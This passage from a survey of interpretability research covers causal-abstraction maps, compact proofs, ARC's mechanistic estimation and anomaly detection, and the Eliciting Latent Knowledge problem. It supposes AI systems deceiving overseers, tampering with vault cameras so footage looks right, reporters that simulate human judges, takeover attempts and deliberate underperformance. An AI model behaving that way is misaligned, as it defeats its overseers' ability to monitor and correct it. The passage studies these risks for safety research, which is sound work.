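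Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task if the map may be arbitrarily complicated. The main assumptions are that no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, that for every possible output, each layer has some activations that lead to it, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

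The map in this proof works rather like a lookup table. No two inputs share the same activations, so the map can identify the input and look up the value of the algorithm's variable for it. Some set of activations produces the output the algorithm requires after a swap, and the map can set the network to those activations. The map therefore carries out the algorithm itself, and the result depends very little on the network.

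Such maps can be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues used a task like the one with B₁ and B₂, except that each input was a list of four numbers. On a network with random weights, a complicated map matched the algorithm on more than 80% of swaps, where guessing would match about half. They also tested language models on sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm for this task has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver's name came first or second. They matched it perfectly to models with random weights, even though those models can't do the task.

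If researchers allow complex nonlinear maps between a network's activations and the variables in an explanation, almost any explanation fits. Most therefore allow only linear maps, which look for variables along fixed directions in the activations. This helped in the largest language model that Sutter and colleagues followed through training, where a linear map's accuracy roughly tracked the model's own ability at the task. But the restriction assumes that networks store information linearly. If a network stores a variable nonlinearly, a linear map will miss it, and researchers may wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the variable. Sutter and colleagues don't know a principled way to decide how much nonlinearity to allow.

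Testing the map on new kinds of input offers some protection. The complicated map did badly when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training, as a lookup table would. But it had worked on new sentences with familiar names, so the new inputs have to differ from the training data in the right way. Geiger and colleagues also think that generalisation and prediction are the best way to study which maps to allow. They note that philosophers faced the same difficulty decades ago, when they tried to define what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation and found that loose rules for mapping made the idea trivial.

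### Explanations of untrained networks

Méloux and colleagues give an example of a false finding in their later paper on dead salmons. They gave BERT, an older language model, random weights and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Several directions in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe could partly predict whether it was. The probe had presumably learned to spot words like "awful", since even random weights give different words different activations.

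Correcting for the number of correlations tested would remove some of these findings. It wouldn't help when several explanations really do fit the network equally well. For that problem, Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would first state which questions the explanation has to answer, which forms it may take, and how to measure its mistakes. Each candidate e then gets a score:

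L(e) = the average, over all the questions q, of the error in e's answer to q

The questions can be about experiments, such as what the network would output if a neuron had a different activation. On this view, no explanation of a network is correct for every purpose, but once researchers have made the three choices, it is a matter of fact which candidates have the lowest score. If several tie, researchers should report all of them.

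When two explanations both answer every question perfectly, asking more questions can break the tie, as the swap would for the two readings of the XOR neurons. Dropping questions would leave them tied, because both would still answer the rest perfectly.

Researchers would also repeat the analysis on comparison networks, such as copies with random weights. If an explanation fits the real network better than it fits any of 20 random copies, the chance of this happening by luck is at most 1 in 21, just under 5%. This protects against explanations that fit random networks just as well, but it can't decide between two explanations that both pass the test. Researchers could still choose questions that favour their preferred explanation, but they would have to disclose the choice.

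The score could be particularly useful when a network has a concept that people lack. Suppose the engineers only allow explanations of the pump network in terms of worn bearings and the pump's age. One of these explanations might easily beat all the others and every random copy, but it would still make many mistakes. The engineers could infer from those mistakes that their list of permitted explanations was too narrow, but not what was missing, or whether it was one new concept or a thousand small rules.

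### Two accounts of the same networks

Rival explanations can also turn out to be parts of a fuller one. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied small networks that combine rearrangements. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways. Given any two of these rearrangements, the network has to find the single one with the same effect as doing one after the other. These rearrangements form what mathematicians call a group, as do the numbers on the 113-hour clock.

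Two earlier teams had explained such networks differently. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix and multiply the matrices, much as the addition network combines angles. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) concluded that the networks instead sort rearrangements into families called cosets, such as the 24 rearrangements that move the first object to third place. It also warns that researchers must treat a proposed mechanism as a theory until they have thoroughly tested it.

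Wu and colleagues found a structure in the weights that both teams had overlooked. A typical network contains five evenly spaced vectors in a four-dimensional space, and the matrices shuffle these vectors among themselves. A rearrangement's contribution to a neuron depends only on where it sends one of the vectors. That vector can go to any of five places, and each place corresponds to a family of 24 rearrangements. Chughtai and colleagues had noticed the matrices, while the other team had found the resulting families.

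Wu and colleagues tested the combined account by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. For 45% of the networks, they could guarantee an accuracy of at least 95%, three times faster than by trying all 14,400 pairs. They couldn't get any useful guarantee from the earlier accounts alone. The combined account therefore captures more of what these networks do, but the weaker guarantees for the other 55% may mean that it fits them less well. Two incompatible accounts of a network can be a sign that neither is complete, although a fuller account may not always reconcile them.

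### Matching every step

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that interpretability has a definite target. They hold that a network that has learned to generalise already contains an explanation of its behaviour, which they call the "ur-explanation", made up of its internal computations and learned representations. A proposed explanation is explanatorily faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation. In practice, it has to predict activations close to the network's own in every layer, as well as the output.

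Their standard is stricter than Gabriel Goh's test of whether a readable version could replace the network, because his test covers only the final result. Their standard would also rule out some of the readings of the XOR network, since a label that is either 0 or 1 can't reproduce a neuron with three levels of activation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the idea that there is one correct explanation with the "no miracles" argument, which philosophers use to defend belief in scientific theories. If physics were badly wrong about electrons, its successful predictions would be a miracle. Likewise, it would be a miracle if an explanation that was badly wrong about how a network works successfully predicted what happens in every layer. They conclude that ur-explanations are well defined and unique.

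The argument supports the first conclusion better than the second. Successful predictions are good evidence that an explanation is roughly right, but two explanations can make the same predictions, as the two formulations of mechanics do. The size of the acceptable error also matters, because several explanations could meet a coarse standard even if a finer one would distinguish between them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that one can only interpret a network at a given level of precision, and that the right level depends on what the explanation is for.

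Explanatory faithfulness still makes sense for a network with no short description, but it is almost useless there. For the network that memorised a million coin tosses, someone could write out every multiplication and addition it performs for toss number 52,318. This record would be perfectly faithful, because it would match the activations in every layer exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call such a record the "straightforward explanation" and point out that every network has one for every input. They don't consider it a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating, but nothing much more concise is available for this network. They also allow that an ur-explanation may consist of memorised answers or faulty rules of thumb, in which case it needn't be interesting.

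A faithful explanation therefore doesn't always help people understand a network. For the addition network, the same short explanation is both faithful and easy to understand, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite it as an example of explanatory faithfulness. For the surname network, the faithful explanation is the full list of rules, and for the pump network it might be a brief formula about overtones that means little to the engineers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture of explanatory optimism amounts to a hope that faithful explanations can also be understood in such cases.

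### Do the categories belong to the model or to the explainer?

A more radical objection is that researchers always supply the categories, so there is nothing in the network for an explanation to match. Pafla and colleagues come close to this position in their June 2026 paper, arguing that what counts as an object depends on what people do with it. A hammer is a hammer because people can grasp it and drive nails with it, which a list of its materials or scratches would leave out. They think people likewise understand a system by having something stable they can act on, not by looking inside it.

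Their main example is a clinic that decides which patients with chest pain should see a cardiologist the same day. It adds 1 point for an abnormal heart trace, 1 for raised troponin (a protein that signals heart damage) and 0.5 for being over 65, and subtracts 1 if there is a clear cause unrelated to the heart. Two points are enough for a same-day referral. A patient over 65 with an abnormal trace has 1.5 points, and a raised troponin result brings the total to 2.5. The staff can explain the referral and work out what would have reversed it. The clinic later adds a chatbot. When a doctor asks it what would happen if only the troponin result changed, it answers that it depends on the overall picture.

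This is a good argument for using simple scores in clinics, but it doesn't show that researchers invent the categories they find in networks. The staff's categories fit the score because someone built the score out of them. Researchers have to test whether a category fits a trained network, and many proposed categories fail.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, accept that people choose the categories but deny that this is a special problem for interpretability. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules, and they may treat the firing of a brain cell as a single event or explain it by the opening and closing of channels in its membrane. No level is the only real one, and scientists choose between them according to what they want to predict or change. Williams and colleagues think researchers should judge ways of dividing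 up a network by the same standard and shouldn't expect to find one true division.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi largely agree that every explanation involves theory. Even a sparse autoencoder, which needs no labels, is built on the assumptions that features are directions and that few are active at once. So researchers can never find a network's "own" categories without making assumptions.

But the comparison with biology applies only to some cases. Descriptions of the heart as a pump and as a collection of cells can both be true because they are at different levels. The two readings of the XOR neuron are at the same level and predict different outputs for the same swap, so at most one can be right about that swap. Researchers can choose to describe the network by its gates, its neurons or its individual weights, but their choice doesn't affect what it outputs when they change the neuron's activation.

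## Can explanation be defined without a human reader?

Swapping activations can show that an explanation is wrong, but a person still has to propose the explanation in terms that people understand. If a network doesn't fit such terms, it may be better to judge an explanation by what a computer can do with it. Some researchers use the explanation to prove how accurate the network is, and treat a shorter proof as a sign of a better explanation. ARC asks how well a program can use the explanation to estimate what the network will do.

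### Compact proofs

The proofs about networks that combine rearrangements showed that someone who knows how a network works can guarantee a minimum accuracy without running it on every possible input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this fact to measure understanding. In their view, a good explanation allows a short proof whose guarantee is close to the network's true accuracy.

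In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a program called a verifier, V(θ, E), checks the explanation. It takes the network's weights θ and an explanation E, and returns an accuracy that the network is certain to reach. In principle, either a person or a machine can write E, and no one needs to be able to read it.

Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers they had trained to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. Each network has a single attention head, which gives every number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller. The head then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights, so the largest gets the highest score. For the list 10, 12, 7, 3, the 12 gets about 92% of the weight.

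There are 64⁴ possible lists, or about 16.8 million. To avoid checking them all, Gross and colleagues proved that a network must be correct on a list if it is correct on certain simpler lists with at most three different numbers. For 10, 12, 7, 3, the simpler lists contain only the largest number (12), the last number (3) and one of the others. They shortened the proof again by using more of the explanation, such as the fact that a number's weight hardly depends on which number comes last.

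| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every list | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Check only simpler lists | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

The last column counts the numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure are right. Without any explanation, they would have to look up 64 answer scores for each of the 16.8 million lists, or slightly over a billion numbers.

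The guarantee drops to 70% because a proof has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. Some of the 102 proof strategies that Gross and colleagues tried guaranteed an accuracy of only about three in a million. The guarantee also depended on how faithful the explanation was. Among short proofs that reduced the attention weights to one simple pattern, networks closer to that pattern tended to have higher guarantees, but even the clearest of these trends accounted for only 41% of the variation.

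The main obstacle was small errors with no apparent structure. The attention weights come from multiplying four matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, each simplification introduced only a small error. But the worst possible combination of these errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting guarantee was useless. Unrelated errors mostly cancel out, but a proof has to allow for them all adding up unless it includes a reason why they don't. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no such reason short enough for people to read.

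Their experiment is better evidence that understanding shortens proofs than that people can gain it from short proofs. They had already worked out the explanation with ordinary methods, and they acknowledge that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insight.

### From guarantees to estimates

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. ARC calls the reasoning behind such an estimate a heuristic argument. A heuristic argument may use unproved assumptions. The most important is the presumption of independence, which treats two quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection.

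Unlike a valid proof, a heuristic argument is always open to revision. ARC illustrates this with a circuit that has three random inputs and outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and x₂ and x₃ are both 1. Each pair is 1 a quarter of the time, so if the pairs were independent, the circuit would output 1 in a sixteenth of cases. Pointing out that x₂ belongs to both pairs improves the argument and corrects the answer to an eighth.

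ARC's standard for a good enough argument is the matching sampling principle, a conjecture about networks that take a context c and a second input x and output a number. For a chess program, c could be a position, x could be the random choices that determine how the game continues, and the output could be 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. ARC states the principle as follows, where M is the network's architecture and θ is its weights.

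For every M there is an estimator G such that, for all weights θ, there is an explanation π, no longer than a fixed multiple of the length of θ, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

1. G takes no longer than a fixed multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
2. Averaged over random contexts, its squared error is no worse than that of 1/ε² random samples:

   E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]]

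3. G is mechanistic.

Here E is an average and Var is a variance. If ε is 0.01, the estimator gets roughly the time that 10,000 runs would take and must be at least as accurate as those runs. The contexts are needed because without them π could simply contain the answer.

ARC expects that π may be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. This makes the goal much easier to define for networks that don't fit human concepts. For the surname network, π could list all forty thousand rules and how often they apply together, because nobody would have to keep them in mind. For the pump network, π could define the quality of the hum with a formula, so no engineer would need to hear it. For the network that memorised a million coin tosses, π could be little more than a note that the tosses follow no pattern. The estimator would then start from a 50% chance of heads and adjust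 it slightly for each toss it had time to look up.

Using a network's structure to make estimates can also take far less computation than sampling. ARC imagines a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold. If each holds for one input in a million and the conditions are independent, a catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this probability directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but measuring the three conditions separately would take only about three million.

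### Even and odd numbers of prime factors

Michael Winer of ARC explains the difference between mechanistic estimates and sampling by asking what fraction of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) have an even number of prime factors. Let λ(n) be 1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, 10 = 2 × 5 has two, so λ(10) = 1, and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three, so λ(12) = −1. The aim is to estimate S, the average of λ over all these numbers.

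Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers at random and finds that 480 have an even number of prime factors and 520 an odd number. The values of λ add up to −40. The two estimates are

sampling: S ≈ −40 / 1,000 = −0.04

mechanistic: S ≈ −40 / 2³⁰ ≈ −0.00000004

Sampling treats the 1,000 numbers as representative and estimates that about 515 million numbers have an even number of prime factors. The mechanistic estimate starts by assuming that λ is equally often 1 and −1, and corrects this only for the numbers checked. It gives 536,870,892, which is 20 less than half of 2³⁰.

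If λ behaves like a series of coin tosses, the mechanistic estimate is much more accurate than sampling. The true value of S would typically be about 1/√(2³⁰), or 0.00003, so an estimate of nearly zero is off by about that much. A sample of 1,000 is typically off by 0.03, a thousand times as much.

The estimate relies on the assumptions that λ averages out to zero and that knowing its value for one number doesn't help in guessing its value for another. Winer writes that mathematicians have proved the first assumption and that the second would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the hypothesis on 20 November 2026, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis'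 Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reports that the community around Lean, the software that checked the proof, has full confidence in it.

The proof doesn't establish independence, though. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that, for any exponent above ½, the total of λ(1) to λ(N) is at most some constant times N to that power. If the hypothesis is true, the total grows hardly faster than a sum of coin tosses would. That is enough for the estimate when N is large, but because the constant is unspecified, it guarantees nothing about 2³⁰ in particular.

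The values of λ are not strictly independent, because doubling a number adds one prime factor, so λ(2n) is always −λ(n). Knowing λ(991,332,184) therefore gives λ(495,666,092), even though Winer uses the first value as an example of one that gives no information about the others.

This mistake is harmless and helps illustrate how ARC expects to deal with failed assumptions. Winer argues that if independence fails, someone can give the estimator a further argument as advice. Here the advice would be that a number and its double cancel out, so pairing numbers off leaves only about a third of them to add up. The accuracy of the near-zero estimate also doesn't depend on whether anyone has proved the Riemann hypothesis.

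### Cumulant propagation

ARC's main success so far is a way to estimate a network's average output without running any inputs through it. The method calculates how the distribution of possible inputs changes from layer to layer. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes this distribution by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages of the activations, and the second-order ones are their variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants are all zero for a bell curve, so they measure how far the activations depart from one.

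The inputs follow a known bell curve, so their cumulants are known. When a layer multiplies activations by weights and adds up the results, the new cumulants can be calculated exactly from the old ones. ReLU is harder, so Wu and colleagues replace it with the polynomial that best fits it for inputs that follow a bell curve. They then calculate the new cumulants up to a chosen order K and ignore the rest.

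A small example shows what this can miss. Suppose two neurons compute A = ReLU(x₁) and B = ReLU(x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are independent and come from a standard bell curve. Each neuron's output has an average of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341, so A − B has an average of 0 and a variance of 0.682. If A − B followed a bell curve, the average of ReLU(A − B) would be 0.329. The correct average is 0.282, because A − B is exactly zero a quarter of the time and so doesn't follow a bell curve. Higher-order cumulants would correct some of this error. The error is also smaller in a wide layer, because each neuron adds up hundreds of activations and the sum is much closer to a bell curve.

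Wu and colleagues proved that this makes their method faster than sampling for networks with random weights. To reach a mean squared error of about ε² in a network with n neurons per layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while their method takes time proportional to n/ε². The proof requires a fixed number of layers, a small enough ε, and polynomials in place of ReLU.

The experiments used ReLU networks with layers of 256 neurons. With two hidden layers, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling, and with four they were 10 to 100 times as efficient. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. Cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once also need special treatment, because without it the error stops shrinking as the layers get wider.

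The method is particularly good at estimating the probability of rare events. Using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a relative error of less than 30%. That many samples would almost always include no such event.

But these networks are untrained, so π has no learned structure to describe, and ARC leaves it empty. The experiments test how well ARC can estimate a network's behaviour from its weights, but not whether it can explain the structure that training produces. In a trained network, the high-order cumulants that the method ignores may be the largest. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, but this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates become less reliable once the weights are no longer random. AIcrowd, which runs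 ARC's contest for estimating the behaviour of random networks, calls doing the same for trained networks "remarkably hard".

ARC has made some progress on an intermediate case, a network with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the last set of weights. For this network, π contains the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates it. Wu and colleagues suggest treating the weights of other trained networks as a mixture of a structured part, which training selected, and a random part.

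### Why ARC wants to watch the training

A network might have a short explanation that nobody could find by studying its weights. Suppose two programs of the same length always give the same outputs. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to rewrite both so that nobody could feasibly tell which version came from which program. They call this indistinguishability obfuscation. If training could produce weights like this, studying them would not reveal which of the two methods the network originally used, even if that method was as simple as the usual check for leap years.

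ARC therefore wants to build the explanation while the network is learning. Whenever training adds structure to the weights, a second process would add a description of it to π. In ARC's formal version, every training process has a matching explaining process that takes at most a fixed multiple of the training time. If both took equally long, the total computation would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

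Ordinary training isn't designed to hide anything, so real networks may be much easier to read than the worst case. ARC wants a method that would still work if a model had learned to deceive its overseers. But the plan would be of little use for a network already trained without a record, unless someone could repeat the training.

Winer connects watching a network train with writing down its structure. The rules of a few board games, a learning algorithm and a random seed completely determine AlphaZero's weights, so a short program can specify the weights. Running that program takes as long as the original training, so it is poorly suited to quick estimates. He suggests that a good explanation might contain a series of programs, each longer than the one before but faster to run. He calls this part of the work half-baked.

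### Christiano's two bets

In August 2026, Paul Christiano wrote that he thinks ARC's plan depends mainly on two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which is close to the no-coincidence principle. The second is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. He considers the second bet much riskier.

*Returning to ARC* estimates a roughly 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. It defines these goals as explaining trained models automatically and efficiently, doing so for models trained on real-world data, and using the explanations to answer questions that sampling can't. It estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%. It also says that if the plan is going to fail, there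 is a significant chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

In the abstract of *Explaining computational phenomena*, a talk that month, Christiano (2026) argues from the history of mathematics that explanations may always be available and also efficient to find. The 167 years between the Riemann hypothesis and its proof are weak evidence against this, because ARC doesn't require proofs, and the coin-toss argument for the behaviour of λ is short and was available long before the proof. A better reason for doubt is that mathematicians' experience comes from phenomena that people could notice. Training can find behaviours that nobody would have noticed, and these may be harder to explain.

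### Is "mechanistic" well enough defined?

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", and without that word the matching sampling principle would be trivial, because ordinary sampling already meets its other two conditions. A summary of the talk *Low probability estimation* suggests that the principle could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, but it can't do so while it relies on "mechanistic" as an undefined term.

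ARC replies that its researchers agree about particular cases well enough for the principle to guide their work. Winer says their usual rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule also applies inside the network. If two neurons are active together on a hundred sample inputs, a mechanistic estimator must not assume that they are active together on others. It may check randomly chosen inputs, as long as it doesn't generalise from them.

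The rule does settle some disputed cases. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, a reader reports calculating the accuracy of AlgZoo's 432-weight network from its weights. The result, 0.953019, matches the sampled figure to the last digit. But sampling gives six reliable decimal places only after more than a hundred billion runs. Unless the reader used a sample that large, they probably sorted the mistakes in one sample into categories and added them up again, which ARC's rule would not allow.

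Beating sampling by a wide margin is also informative, even without a definition of explanation. Wu and colleagues found that sampling with more evenly spaced inputs was up to about ten times as efficient as ordinary sampling. So a modest advantage doesn't require analyzing the network, but it is hard to see how a 1,000-fold advantage could arise without such analysis.

### Is independence the right starting point?

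Some interpretability researchers outside ARC accept that studying independence is useful but doubt that it can be the foundation for explaining networks in general. Trained networks may have special structure, such as hierarchies or approximate symmetries, that may be best described in terms that have little to do with statistical independence. They would prefer to develop the theory from structures that researchers have found in networks.

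ARC replies in part that its plan no longer depends on independence alone. Winer also counts treating a distribution as a bell curve, or a function as a simple polynomial, as a heuristic assumption, and his current best guess is that structure should be described through compression. ARC claims only that when such an assumption fails, there is a better argument that accounts for the failure. This general claim is very hard to refute, because ARC can always say that nobody has found the better argument yet. The matching sampling principle is more useful as a test, because a proposed estimator for a particular kind of network can be checked against sampling.

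Language models pose a further problem because some of what they do has no reason inside the model. A model that follows "Barack" with "Obama" has learned a fact about the world, and no analysis of its weights could derive that fact from anything deeper. The inputs also come from real people and follow no known formula. Winer proposes learning about the inputs from samples but analysing the model mechanistically. He argues that training has optimised the model to look good to people and may have taught it to fool them, whereas nobody has optimised the world that way unless someone has tampered with the data. ARC has spent little time on this part of the plan, and it isn't obvious how to separate a language model's facts from its reasoning.

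### A number without a reason

Even a perfect estimator might predict a model's failure without helping anyone understand it. A reader of *Returning to ARC* asked what ARC's explanation of a chess program would look like. Christiano answered that it would not let anyone explain the rules of chess to a person. If the program sometimes chose not to play well, the explanation wouldn't contain the word "trying" either, but the estimated chance of winning a given game would be lower when the program wasn't trying. Similarly, he expects the estimated chance that an investigation would find something horribly wrong to jump when an AI begins a takeover attempt.

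That number might be enough for someone deciding whether to switch a model off. It would be much less useful to a scientist who wanted to learn what the model knows, or to an engineer who had to find the cause of a fault. Similarly, mathematicians can be certain that the Riemann hypothesis is true without having learned why. Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code with no accompanying paper, and the headline of TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) describes it as unreadable to humans.

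The number is also useful only if it estimates the right thing. Suppose an AI guards a diamond, and people judge its work from camera pictures. The pictures look right if the diamond is safe, but also if the AI has tampered with the cameras. An estimate of how often the pictures will look right can't distinguish these cases.

ARC's proposed solution is mechanistic anomaly detection. In a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, Mark Xu of ARC introduced it with the example of a factory that looks for faulty products. The factory may not know what a bad product looks like, but it knows that the average one is good, so it can look for unusual products. ARC would look for unusual reasons instead. It would first explain why the pictures normally look right, then flag any case where they look right for some other reason. A program could do this without putting either reason into words.

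The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has not worked out how to check whether a particular case of a behaviour is "because of" a given explanation. Its earlier paper *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* included this check in ARC's plan and predicted significant progress on it within six months. In 2026, Winer wrote that nobody had turned mechanistic anomaly detection, which depends on this check, into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. Some of his colleagues remain optimistic, but ARC has mostly set the idea aside while it works on explaining why models perform well.

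## Would answers to particular questions be enough?

A true answer to one question, such as whether a model is lying, would often satisfy people who now ask for an explanation of the whole model. For example, the owner of a diamond guarded by an AI wants to know whether the diamond is still there, and she doesn't need to know how the AI works. Some researchers only want work on a model's internals to help with a practical task, whether or not anyone ends up understanding the model. Both aims look easier than a full explanation, especially where human concepts don't fit.

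### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical vault full of sensors and machinery. A network called the predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage, and the AI carries out the actions that lead to the best-looking results. The footage may look right only because of tampering, which people won't notice if the actions are too complicated to follow.

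To predict that footage correctly, the predictor's internal calculations must take the tampering into account. Christiano and colleagues want to add a second output, the reporter, which uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The obvious way to train a reporter is on scenes so simple that people are sure of the answer, in the hope that it will also answer truthfully about harder ones.

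Two very different reporters, a direct translator and a human simulator, would do equally well in this training. To make the difference precise, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people each use a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each position (x, y, z), while a person has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "abroad". A direct translator finds the diamond among the predictor's positions and looks up the matching human value. A human simulator uses only the footage and the actions to work out what a person would conclude from them.

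| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy theft in plain view | No | No |
| A theft behind a convincing fake picture | No | Yes |

Training covers only scenes like the top two. People labeled these scenes by watching footage, so a human simulator, which predicts what a person would say, matches the labels perfectly. If people mislabel a scene, the simulator scores better than a model that answers correctly, because it repeats their mistake.

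Better labels would penalise some reporters that simulate a person, but not all of them. To get such labels, a person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the scenes truthfully. If people could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera, the operator might exploit one that an observer has overlooked. The labels would then penalise a reporter that simulates this observer, but not one that simulates a more careful person who checks all hundred. That second reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that nobody knows. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but training might give the predictor knowledge that scientific research would need far more computation to reach.

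Christiano and colleagues also considered penalising complicated reporters, since a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But a translator becomes more complicated as the predictor's variables get further from human ones, while the simulator stays the same size. The penalty could therefore favour the wrong reporter when human concepts fit the predictor badly.

These objections are thought experiments. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, so they haven't shown that ordinary training would produce a human simulator. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that some method works even in the worst case. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model with evaluators of varying quality, telling it each time how good the evaluator is, and then asking for answers that would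 satisfy an ideal evaluator. But none of the training examples come from an ideal evaluator, and a model that learned to say what a better-informed person would say might fit them as well as one that learned to tell the truth.

### Does the question have an answer inside the model?

*Prizes for ELK proposals*, which invited solutions to the problem, assumes that both Bayes nets reflect the same reality and that some map between them exists. That's easy to believe when there is a variable for every position, but harder when an AI predicts a society's future from principles about how ideas spread, without representing any individual's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, where the AI's calculations contain nothing that people would recognise as an abstraction.

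The essay *core assumptions of elk* argues that the problem is unsolvable unless "diamond" is also a natural concept for the predictor, and is useful to it for roughly the same reasons it is useful to people. Otherwise nothing would distinguish the direct translator from other reporters, at least from a human point of view. The essay compares two ways of tracking the footballer Lionel Messi. A GPS device works because he moves continuously, so his last position is a good guide to his next. Following news about his matches and private life works for quite different reasons. Someone who knew only the GPS method might look for a moving dot in the news method and never find one.

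There is still a fact about where Messi or the diamond is, but the model may contain no trace of it. Suppose a fake picture permanently covers the camera, and the diamond's fate has no later effect on the footage. The predictor has to represent the fake picture, but representing whether the diamond is still there wouldn't improve its predictions. The model would then contain an answer to "Does the camera show the real room?" but not to "Is the diamond there?" Christiano and colleagues allow for this, since one of their signs that a model knows a fact is that the fact affects how well the model can do its job.

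*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) offers a way to carry a quantity from one model of the world to another. Suppose U assigns a number to each state in the old model, and φ maps each state in the new model to states in the old one. The number for a new state s is then U(φ(s)). Because the match may be imperfect, φ gives probabilities over old states, and it is chosen so that both models make similar predictions about sensory input.

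For the diamond, U could be 1 if it is in the vault and 0 if it isn't. If φ matches some new state 70% to "in the vault" and 30% to "abroad", the average is 0.7. That number could reflect how badly the old question fits the new model rather than uncertainty about the diamond, since the new model may specify the position of every atom. A search for the best φ will also return a result even when every φ fits badly, so getting an answer out of a model is no evidence that the question made sense there.

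*Natural Latents* (2025) proves that under certain conditions one agent's concepts must be translatable into another's. It assumes the two agents make the same predictions about what they observe and differ only in their internal variables. The predictor in the vault is dangerous because it predicts things that people can't, so it isn't clear how far the guarantee applies.

### Only clear-cut cases

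Christiano and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by restricting the problem. They count a reporter as failing only if its answer is unambiguously wrong and the model had the information to answer correctly. The question must already mean something to people, and the right answer must be clear to anyone who understood what had happened, so the reporter doesn't have to explain new concepts.

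They test this on an AI that describes the world as constantly changing fields, with no lasting objects. Someone asks it whether a chair is the same one as a minute ago. Ordinarily the AI should say yes, since in human terms the chair looks the same because it is the same chair. If someone has swapped it for a replica, "yes" is plainly wrong. If someone has replaced it piece by piece, people could argue about whether it is the same chair, but "nothing has happened to it" would still be false. It is more useful to ask why the chair looks the same, because that question often has a clear answer even when the question about sameness doesn't.

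The restriction works less well for concepts that are mistaken. Suppose people believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and the AI knows about viruses. Ten guests fall ill after a party. Christiano and colleagues would like the AI to say that miasma was present if the guests had flu, and absent if somebody poisoned them. This answer keeps the distinction people were relying on but leaves them believing in miasma. Christiano and colleagues concede that such a case is too unclear to count against a method, so the restriction excludes this difficulty.

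That is reasonable if the questions that matter are more like the one about the chair. Christiano and colleagues think they are, because something has already gone wrong once it is debatable whether people are alive and healthy. But they chose the diamond partly because questions about it concern an object in the outside world, unlike the question of whether an AI is "lying". The concept of "belief" might turn out to be more like miasma when applied to a neural network.

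### Is the model lying?

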